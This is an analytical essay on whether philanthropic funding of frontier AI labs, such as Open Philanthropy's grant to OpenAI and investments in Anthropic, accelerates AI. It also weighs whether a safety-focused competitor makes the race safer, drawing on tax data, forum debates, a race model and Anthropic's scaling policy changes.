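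Aschenbrenner and Trammell mainly study the pace of technology in general, in a society that responds sensibly to danger as it grows richer. A grant to a frontier lab instead speeds up one technology ahead of the laws and defences that would accompany it, so someone could accept their result and still object to the grant. Aschenbrenner himself argued in a 2023 post that far too few people were working on alignment.

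Bostrom's 2002 point that superintelligence would reduce other risks has the same structure. If all other threats to humanity together carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them, then getting it a year earlier would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Getting it earlier would be worthwhile only if losing a year of preparation raised the risk from AI by less than 0.1 points. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% or more, and thinks preparation can change it much, would find that hard to believe.

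Other defenders of speed give more weight to people alive now. In a comment quoted in *casebash's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that faster AI will bring large medical and economic benefits sooner, without predictably causing long-term harm that outweighs them. Every year of delay does mean that some people die of diseases AI might have cured. The commenter also doubts that the harms are predictable, so the disagreement is only partly about values. A funder who supports a lab to prevent extinction cannot easily use this argument, because it assumes that the main reason for the grant is weak.

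### Telling safety work from capabilities work

So far the argument has treated safety and capabilities as separate quantities. But Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that helpful and damaging methods in technology in general were too closely mixed for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs".

*Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the doubt to AI. One common definition of alignment is getting a system to do what its user intends. Users intend a chess program to win, so by that definition a stronger program is also better aligned. The post also cites a 2018 proposal from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They meant it as a safety method, and it also improved accuracy in classifying images.

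One person who replied to *Alignment and capabilities* insists that the distinction is "not fuzzy at all", and counts a method as alignment only if it would keep working on an AI much more capable than people. This definition is clear, but nobody can yet test whether a method meets it, because no such AI is available to experiment on. A funder deciding on a grant this year would have to guess which projects qualify.

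The longest dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method Christiano defended in 2023. People compare two outputs from a system and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first system then trains to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. They were trying to solve the safety problem of giving AI systems goals that people can recognise but not define.

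Five years later, the method's commercial value was clear. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used a version of the same method. Critics of the safety field concluded that the field's best-known success had helped start an AI boom.

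Christiano replied that RLHF had mattered less to the boom than his critics thought. Companies could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have found other fixes for the most obvious faults. He also saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. His critics answered that ChatGPT had drawn enormous investment into AI, so even a small share of the responsibility was significant. The two sides disagree about what companies would have done without RLHF, which no experiment can settle, but nobody seriously disputes that a method designed for safety made the product better.

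In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. They ran dozens of language models through standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's results into one capabilities score. Then they checked how closely scores on safety tests correlated with the capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means that the safety test ranks models in the same order as the capabilities score, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

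Scores on a widely used test of truthfulness and another of ethical knowledge had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The correlation depends heavily on what a test measures, and two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave about 0.95 and 0.2. More capable models did worse on some tests, particularly one that checks for knowledge useful in making weapons. Ren and colleagues warned that labs could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, and they advised researchers to focus on properties that do not improve automatically with capability.

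A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable, since people are better off with truthful models however the truthfulness came about. But a lab trying to build a better model will probably produce that improvement anyway, so in the growth model, money spent on it should hardly count as a separate gain in safety. A funder would do better to pay for work on properties that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

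Some critics think even that is unwise if the work takes place inside a lab. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Both can happen, but examples alone can't show how often these harms outweigh the benefit. Nielsen also worries that successful alignment, whether achieved in a lab or elsewhere, would not protect people from whoever controls the AI. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult.

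Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, proposes to stop sorting research into alignment and capabilities. He argues that these are mainly properties of AI systems, and that one research project can change both how inclined a system is to do what people want and how capable it is. He suggests asking instead whether the research has features that make it valuable. One is a focus on a system's worst behaviour, whereas product development tends to focus on typical behaviour. Another is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how neural networks work, not just to make them work.

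These tests are easier to apply than a forecast about superintelligence. Applying them to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which the lab could spend on any of its work, would have raised useful questions. But they don't guarantee safety, because a scientific discovery about neural networks can make the networks cheaper to train, as Tallinn warned.

### Ngo and Agrippa, 2022 and 2026

Ngo came to this view after taking the other side of a related argument. In 2022 Agrippa, a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people there treated capabilities research as a normal job when so many of them thought it might end the world. In *All of agrippa's Comments + Replies*, Agrippa later explained that the complaint was prompted by meeting yet another capabilities researcher at a fellowship run by FTX, the exchange that also invested in Anthropic. Agrippa compared such researchers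 to lobbyists for nuclear weapons and thought there was a strong case for ostracising them.

Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, defended tolerance of capabilities researchers. He was fairly uncertain whether capabilities work was among the most harmful things a person could do directly. Even if it was, he wrote, it was also among the most valuable ways to gain skills, and people could move to alignment later. He preferred the existing norms to ostracism until newcomers could learn about as well by working on alignment from the start. Agrippa summed up Ngo's position as accepting five capabilities researchers in exchange for one safety researcher.

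*All of Agrippa's Comments + Replies* uses the differential principle to reach the opposite conclusion. Agrippa argues that if safety has to stay ahead of capabilities, and a researcher advances alignment much more slowly than capabilities, then someone who spends one year on capabilities and ten on alignment may still do harm overall.

Aschenbrenner's figures allow a rough check on both. In a 2023 post, he estimated that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning, about 300 for every safety researcher. If there are 100,000 capabilities researchers who contribute equally, and 300 safety researchers, one extra person-year of capabilities work brings dangerous AI forward by about five minutes and costs the safety researchers roughly a day of work in total. Both Ngo's exchange and Agrippa's ten years of alignment seem well worth that loss.

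But researchers do not contribute equally. If 1,000 people at the leading labs make all the progress that matters, each extra year of work there takes about 0.3 researcher-years from the safety field. Five capabilities researchers would then take away 1.5 safety researcher-years for every one they add, making Ngo's exchange a net loss. Agrippa's example would still be a large net gain, unless most alignment research achieves very little or, as Soares believes, the scarce resource is calendar time.

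The thread revived in 2026, four years later, when Ngo was asked what he now thought. He replied that "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was", but he did not fully endorse Agrippa's position. He wrote that a better response in 2022 would have been to ask what the two kinds of research were, and whether anyone could distinguish them clearly enough to decide whom to ostracise. He would also have asked how, if they were so similar, people could think that one was extremely good and the other extremely bad.

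That concession is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but it weakens both sides' accounting. Ngo's original case depended on capabilities researchers moving into safety work that was clearly different, and Agrippa's depended on a reliable way to identify the people to shun. The same problem affects a funder who defends a grant by counting a lab's safety staff and a critic who dismisses it by counting everyone else. Both would have to look at how particular projects affect the arrival date and the world's preparation. Ngo doubts that funders can do this well. In another forum comment, he wrote that they struggle to predict who will do good safety research, and that even in hindsight it is hard to tell which research was good.

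## How much a funder's support speeds up a lab

How much a funder speeds up AI depends on how much of a lab's budget the funder paid and who would have paid otherwise. OpenAI is the easiest lab to check because, as a nonprofit, it had to file public tax returns, and its founders testified under oath about its early finances in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### The grant and OpenAI's budget

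Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI often start from the $7.9 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That implies a budget of nearly $32 million, so the grant, at $10 million a year, would have been just under a third of it. The tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show slightly lower spending, which makes the grant's share slightly higher.

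| Year | Donations received | Spending | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | No grant yet |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | Not meaningful |

The last row has no useful share because OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and most of its spending moved there.

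The table is based on Open Philanthropy's announced plan to pay in three equal instalments, but the actual payments may have differed. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 that OpenAI received and counted only in 2018. The sum matches both the rest of Open Philanthropy's grant and the $20 million that Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve, gave in 2018 according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. If the money was Open Philanthropy's, the grant paid for about 39% of OpenAI's 2018 spending.

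The share of total donations depends less on timing. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2021, so the $30 million was between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Musk donated $38 million, according to a figure in his lawsuit reported by Desmarais (2026). Together, the two contributions made up about half of the total.

The $30 million grant was large by OpenAI's standards. About half of the 2017 budget went on salaries, and the six best-paid researchers earned $3.6 million between them, so one year's instalment of the grant could have paid all six almost three times over. At the 2018 rate of spending, the whole grant would have kept OpenAI running for seven months. Seven months is a reasonable first estimate of how far the grant could have advanced the lab, if nobody else had supplied the money and if research progressed in proportion to spending.

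### Whether someone else would have paid

Someone on the funder's side disputed the first of those conditions in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, after rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. The commenter saw effectively no chance that the lack of a grant would have stopped OpenAI from starting. They thought OpenAI would most likely have had less money in reserve, and so would have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit arm sooner. Its first donors might instead have promised more. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had apparently treated the grant as welcome but optional.

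The commenter is right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. It launched in December 2015 and had spent $11 million before Open Philanthropy paid anything. But a critic only has to claim that the grant let OpenAI do more research than it otherwise could have.

The suggestion that other donors would have stepped in looks weaker after the trial. Musk had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against him, but all donors together gave about 13% of that sum in six years. In August and September 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company and failed to agree on who would control it. Altman testified that Musk then cut off his quarterly donations of $5 million, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Musk had therefore been giving $20 million a year, twice as much as Open Philanthropy was due to give.

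Donors did not fill the gap. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna funded Open Philanthropy's grants, was one of the main donors that year, so part of that sum was the money in dispute. Altman told the court that Musk's departure raised questions about whether OpenAI could raise funds without him, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

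Tax data support Altman's claim that OpenAI was short of money. OpenAI ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million, about two weeks of spending. Altman did have a reason to stress the shortage, because OpenAI's defence was that charity could never have paid for the computers it needed. Musk's lawyer replied that Stanford had raised $3 billion.

The lab's other large sources of income had reassured Open Philanthropy, but one of them ended within a year. The remaining instalments of the grant then mattered more to the lab than Open Philanthropy could have expected in March 2017.

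The commenter's main prediction, an earlier funding round, is plausible because the founders had already discussed a for-profit company and knew that donations would not be enough. In December 2018 Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to a timeline published by OpenAI. But investors might not have agreed. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that his investment in OpenAI was the only one in more than 20 years for which he had sent his backers a letter of apology, because he knew how foolhardy it looked. It was twice the size of any first investment his firm had made before.

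If the commenter is right, the grant may have slowed OpenAI down. By March 2019, two instalments would have covered nearly five months of spending at the 2018 rate. Without them, OpenAI might have turned to investors in the autumn of 2018 and begun earlier the fundraising that led to $13 billion from Microsoft. Or it might have gone to investors with weaker results, raised less, and spent longer catching up. Nobody can be very confident which would have happened, so the grant's effect could plausibly be anywhere from delaying OpenAI by a few months to speeding it up by about seven.

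### Drawing from an urn

A critic in the same discussion worried about the second case, in which OpenAI ran out of money before it had anything impressive enough to show a company like Microsoft. The critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a winner, a model so impressive that it attracts much larger sums. Researchers cannot tell in advance which experiment will win, and when one disappoints, whether they adjust it and try again or give up on the approach may depend on how much money they have left.

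The chance of at least one winner is one minus the chance that every draw fails:

> chance of a breakthrough in *n* draws = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A $30 million grant buys 30 more draws. What they add depends on how many the lab could already afford.

| Draws without the grant | Chance of a winner | Chance with 30 more draws | Gain | Gain if each draw has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 points | 3.0 points |
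| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 points | 1.1 points |

The critic accepted that the gain must be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. The commenter who defended the grant thought OpenAI did have that access, because the original donors had pledged up to $1 billion, which would put it in the bottom row. But the donations that arrived came to about $103 million without the grant. That is enough for 103 draws, which puts OpenAI in the middle row.

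The comparison also depends on how rare breakthroughs are (last column). If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the grant matters less to a poor lab and more to a rich one, because even 1,000 draws leave a substantial chance of failure.

The commenter, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, thought the whole analogy was bad. Vicarious was a secretive AI company that Open Philanthropy had also considered as a partner, and the commenter had watched it raise several rounds without a spectacular result. It needed some smaller milestones and an investor who liked its story. The commenter argued that OpenAI, likewise, needed to find another $30 million when its money ran low, at whatever price investors would accept, rather than a billion dollars from Microsoft. The critic replied that companies applying known methods may raise money predictably, but labs trying to advance the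 state of the art do not. Vicarious doesn't fit that reply well, because it was purely a research lab for most of its existence.

The table gives the chance that a lab ever succeeds, but acceleration is about when it succeeds. If OpenAI would have kept drawing until it won, 30 free draws bring the winning draw forward by the time the lab would have needed to pay for 30 draws itself. That is the same seven months as before at the 2018 rate of spending, and eleven days for a lab that spends $1 billion a year.

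The right estimate therefore depends on when OpenAI produced the results that persuaded investors. If ChatGPT persuaded them, the shorter estimate is closer, because it appeared in late 2022, after Microsoft had begun to invest, and by then $30 million would have bought OpenAI very little time. If results from 2017 and 2018 persuaded them, the longer estimate is closer, because the grant helped pay for work that made later results possible. Altman's testimony gives some support to the longer estimate. He said that beating top human players of the video game Dota 2 in 2017 convinced OpenAI that it had to raise far more money for computers. But that victory came within months of the grant, and OpenAI might well have managed it without Open Philanthropy.

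None of these figures is an estimate for AI as a whole. If OpenAI had missed a breakthrough, a rival lab might have found it some months later.

### Staff

Another participant in the forum debate, who thought the grant was probably good, considered the money almost irrelevant to speed and believed that the people mattered instead. Many OpenAI employees had come from effective altruism, the movement that applies evidence and reasoning to doing good, or shared its concern for the long-term future. The commenter estimated that their work had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years.

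That is a very large effect, and the commenter said it was larger than most people they talked to would accept. It is an estimate, and the commenter did not explain how they arrived at it. One objection is that an employee's contribution has to be compared with that of the person who would have had the job instead. OpenAI paid well and had many applicants, so it would usually have filled the job if a safety-minded engineer had stayed away. For the effect to be three years, the replacements would have to have been much worse, and no other lab could have closed the gap in the meantime. Three years is hard to believe because Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Six months is easier to defend, since a few unusually good researchers can change what a whole lab works on.

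Even if the estimate is right, the grant caused only part of it. As the commenter also pointed out, most of these people would have worked at OpenAI anyway. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the best known, were already there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. OpenAI could also attract people with its salaries, its computers and its other good researchers. The grant persuaded some undecided people that the lab deserved their help, and paid the wages of some who would not otherwise have had a job there.

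> speed-up due to the grant = speed-up from safety-minded staff × share of their work that depended on the grant

If one-twentieth of their work depended on the grant, the commenter's range becomes nine days to just under two months, and if a fifth did, about five weeks to seven months. Nobody has surveyed these employees about why they joined, so the share is a guess. But even a small share of a large staff effect can outweigh the eleven days gained through money.

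The commenter thought it was probably good on balance that these people worked at OpenAI, because some did safety research and others gained influence, but did not think the capabilities work was good on its own. A funder who credits the grant with bringing in safety researchers must also count the harm from the engineers who came for the same reason.

### New shares and existing shares

OpenAI received a grant, but most of the other funders bought shares. Buying shares funds a lab directly only when the lab issues new ones, which gives it money to spend on computers and staff. If an employee or early investor is selling existing shares, the money goes to them instead. The early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic took part in rounds that raised money for the companies.

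In Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, investors bought 1,127 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 1,103 million of these and received $91.6 billion before fees, while existing holders sold the other 24 million for about $2 billion. So about $81 of every $83 that investors paid in the offering went to Anthropic. The company received nothing when someone bought a share on the stock exchange a week later.

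Buying existing shares can still help a lab indirectly. More buyers push up the share price, which lets the company raise the same sum by issuing fewer shares, or offer its staff more valuable ones. Early investors are also more willing to buy new shares if they know they can sell them later. The seller may also reinvest some of the money in AI. If $10 million of existing shares changes hands and the seller puts a fifth of it into another AI start-up, the industry gains $2 million of new capital, compared with $10 million if the buyer had bought new shares from the lab.

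For a funder with Tallinn's aims, buying existing shares looks like the better way to invest, because it displaces an indifferent owner more reliably than joining a funding round does. But a founder has no need to offer anything to someone who buys shares from a former employee, whereas an investor whose money pays next year's computing bill may be offered a board seat or regular meetings. At Anthropic, the votes that come with such shares would not help much either, because the company's co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

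### Labs at their present size

That filing also contains Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, or about $190 million a day. Some of this was not cash, including $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, but leaving out the non-cash charges would hardly change the comparison with earlier support.

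| Sum | How long it would cover Anthropic's expenses |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, $30 million | Under 4 hours |
| Anthropic's first large round, $124 million | 16 hours |
| Anthropic's second round, $580 million | 3 days |
| Tallinn's upper guess for a year of AI safety spending worldwide, $1 billion | 5 days |
| Anthropic's proceeds from its listing and a private sale at the same time, $117.6 billion | 20 months |

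Anthropic's revenue from customers in the quarter was $17 billion, which covered 97% of its operating expenses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that before the listing, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It could use more capital, because it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. But a philanthropist's $30 million would not change which data centres it builds, or when.

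So the acceleration objection, as far as it concerns money, is now weak for a lab of Anthropic's size. In 2017, $10 million a year could cover a third of a leading lab's expenses. The same sum is about 0.014% of Anthropic's expenses at the latest rate, and a donor would need more than $24 billion a year to cover as large a share as Open Philanthropy did.

The funder's bargaining power has shrunk for the same reason. When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale, and those shares carry almost no voting rights. Commercial partners can press a lab in other ways, since some supply its chips, but a philanthropist who offers a thousandth of that sum has little to bargain with. Tallinn, who invested when Anthropic was small, said on Manifold that each stakeholder had less and less voice as the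 company grew.

A philanthropist who backs a new lab with a dozen employees, however, may again be paying a third of its costs, which would give the founders good reason to listen. The money would also fund a good deal of extra research, as it did at OpenAI in 2017.

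## Whether a safety-minded competitor makes the race safer

A donor who helps start a new AI lab also gives every other lab another rival. People who fear AI disagree about whether this makes the race safer when the new lab is unusually careful. Some think it makes every lab hurry, while others think it stops a careless company from building powerful AI first.

### DeepMind in 2017, Facebook in 2044

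Soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI had ended a fairly safe situation by giving DeepMind a credible rival. He thought DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but could no longer take the time. Suspicion would make this worse, because each lab trusts itself more than the other. If one seemed to be rushing, the other might release a system it considered only probably safe in order to be first. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help other competitors, some of them less careful.

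Several readers told Hoffman there had never been a two-lab race. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Another reader blamed DeepMind itself, whose Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and alarmed governments across Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind's lead, but added that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same judgement.

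In 2022, Scott Alexander accepted on Astral Codex Ten that creating OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind. But now that the careful labs existed, he feared that a public campaign against them would let companies such as Facebook take the lead. He asked readers whether they would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even at some sacrifice, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

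Alexander made these dates up, and he admitted that the real gap might be 30 years, long enough for alignment research to succeed. Suppose that in 2040 superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if OpenAI built it and 30% if Facebook did. Waiting four more years for Facebook would be safer only if the risk fell by more than 2.5 percentage points a year. If the gap were 30 years, a fall of just over a third of a point a year would be enough.

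The two arguments also concern different decisions, since Hoffman objected to adding a lab and Alexander to weakening an existing one. An investor considering Anthropic in 2021 was deciding whether to help add a lab, so Alexander's dates don't settle that decision, even if he was right about them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger of competition. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

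A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by the capability range. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity, since the win is only valuable if no disaster follows. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in one race out of *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those races it has added to the danger for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

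> safety × enmity ÷ capability range = 1 ÷ number of teams

> safety = capability range ÷ (number of teams × enmity), with a maximum of 1

At this level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety alone. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
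|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | No race |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

Hoffman and his readers could both find support in the middle column. OpenAI's arrival raised the risk from zero to 50% if DeepMind was the only serious lab, but only from 80% to 83% if there were already five. The size of the harm therefore depended almost entirely on who counted as a competitor in 2017, which Hoffman and his readers disputed.

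When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins and can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. This matches Hoffman's picture of a leader that takes its time because its lead allows it to. As more teams join, the gap between the top two tends to shrink, so the winner tends to be less cautious.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. In a version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know only their own capability, mainly the weak ones take risks. With a range of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because the winner out of five is rarely weak. More teams lower the risk only if skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

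All the teams in the paper have the same motives, so none of them is a safety-minded competitor. The following illustration, which is not a result from the paper, adds one. Two ordinary teams each have a safety of 0.5, and their joint risk is 50%. A third team joins and always chooses complete safety. It wins only if its capability exceeds each of theirs by more than 0.5, which happens in one race out of 24. If the others do not react, the risk falls to about 48%.

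But the ordinary teams have a reason to become less cautious. Each is now slightly less likely to win, so caution protects it in fewer races, and its best level of caution falls from 0.50 to about 0.48. That brings the risk back up to 49.9%. The careful team wins so rarely that it barely reduces the risk.

If the third team gives up its caution and behaves like the others, the risk is 67%. A funder would be risking an increase of nearly 17 points for a reduction of at most 2 points. The funder would need to be almost 90% sure that the new lab would stay fully careful even if the rivals never reacted, and more than 99% sure if they did.

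The illustration leaves out other ways a careful lab can help. Such a lab might make its rivals less hostile, or invent precautions that slow them down less. With three ordinary teams, the risk falls back to 50% if enmity drops by a third, or if the capability range rises from 1 to 1.5, which makes cutting corners less advantageous. Whether Anthropic has made the race safer depends mostly on effects like these. The model also doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to assess the value of Alexander's four extra years of preparation.

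### Anthropic's theory and its early restraint

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic to reduce the risk from the whole industry, not just from Anthropic's models. He calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and it would attract staff through responsible practices that its rivals would then have to match. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

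Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a small number of researchers have a lot of bargaining power. But he names no practice or company, and he is not a neutral source.

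At first Anthropic also tried not to speed up its rivals. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale the following March, when it no longer looked far ahead of what the public could already use.

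Anthropic gave up an early commercial lead by waiting, which is good evidence that it was sincere. But another company started the boom anyway, as Alexander would have expected, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by at most a few months.

Anthropic did not maintain this restraint as a general policy. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised scores above those of OpenAI's best model on many standard tests. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei, its chief executive, was warning about. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to raise other companies' safety standards, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

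### The scaling policy

Anthropic's best-known attempt to set an example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards before going further.

Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The timing fits a race to the top, but the British government was also pressing labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. Some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring companies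 to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The policy changed Anthropic's own behaviour too. To meet its third safety level, Anthropic built systems to screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it began applying that level's safeguards in May 2025. Other parts of the policy worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished after newer models had come out.

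The policy has also changed several times:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months of accumulated improvements, instead of every three |
| May 2025 | No requirement for third-level security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Public goals and regular risk reports replace the unconditional promise to pause |
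| April 2026 | Outside review of risk reports possible at the request of Anthropic's trust |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep this commitment regardless of what others do. It attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

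Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, gives a reason very close to Alexander's. If one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind.

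Hoffman's side sees this as the effect of competition on a careful lab. Alexander's side can reply that keeping the old promise might have let a worse lab take the lead. Both can be right, but a funder who backed Anthropic because it would hold back regardless of what its rivals did has lost part of that reason. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

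Anthropic has retained some promises that depend on its competitors. It promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leading team behaves almost exactly this way when all teams know one another's capabilities, slowing down for safety only as much as its lead allows.

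Anthropic has promised that if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying its own work if necessary. This could help labs leave the dangerous equilibrium together, because none would have to go first. But the promise requires strong evidence about what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

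### The delayed release of November 2026

Some recent delays followed government requests and had little to do with competition over safety. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the models' hacking abilities. It later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

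In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, responded favourably. Karpf thought the industry should not set its own pace, and noted that the proposal came from the company in the lead.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is delaying its newest model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

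The delay is the clearest recent case of Anthropic giving up part of its lead for safety, and it came after the company had dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic delayed only the release. A lab's staff can use a finished model in their own research before it is released, so the lab may lose sales without losing much ground in the race. Holding a model back does have the advantage of spurring rivals less, because they cannot test it.

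Alexander's 2022 fear will look well founded if other labs use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, but if they delay their own models, it will be the best example so far of a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. That is an early sign of willingness, but it commits OpenAI to little, and no rival has yet had time to show what it will do.

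### Ratings of the labs

The most prominent attempt to compare labs on safety is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, including transparency, safety frameworks and governance. According to Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas. The panel criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

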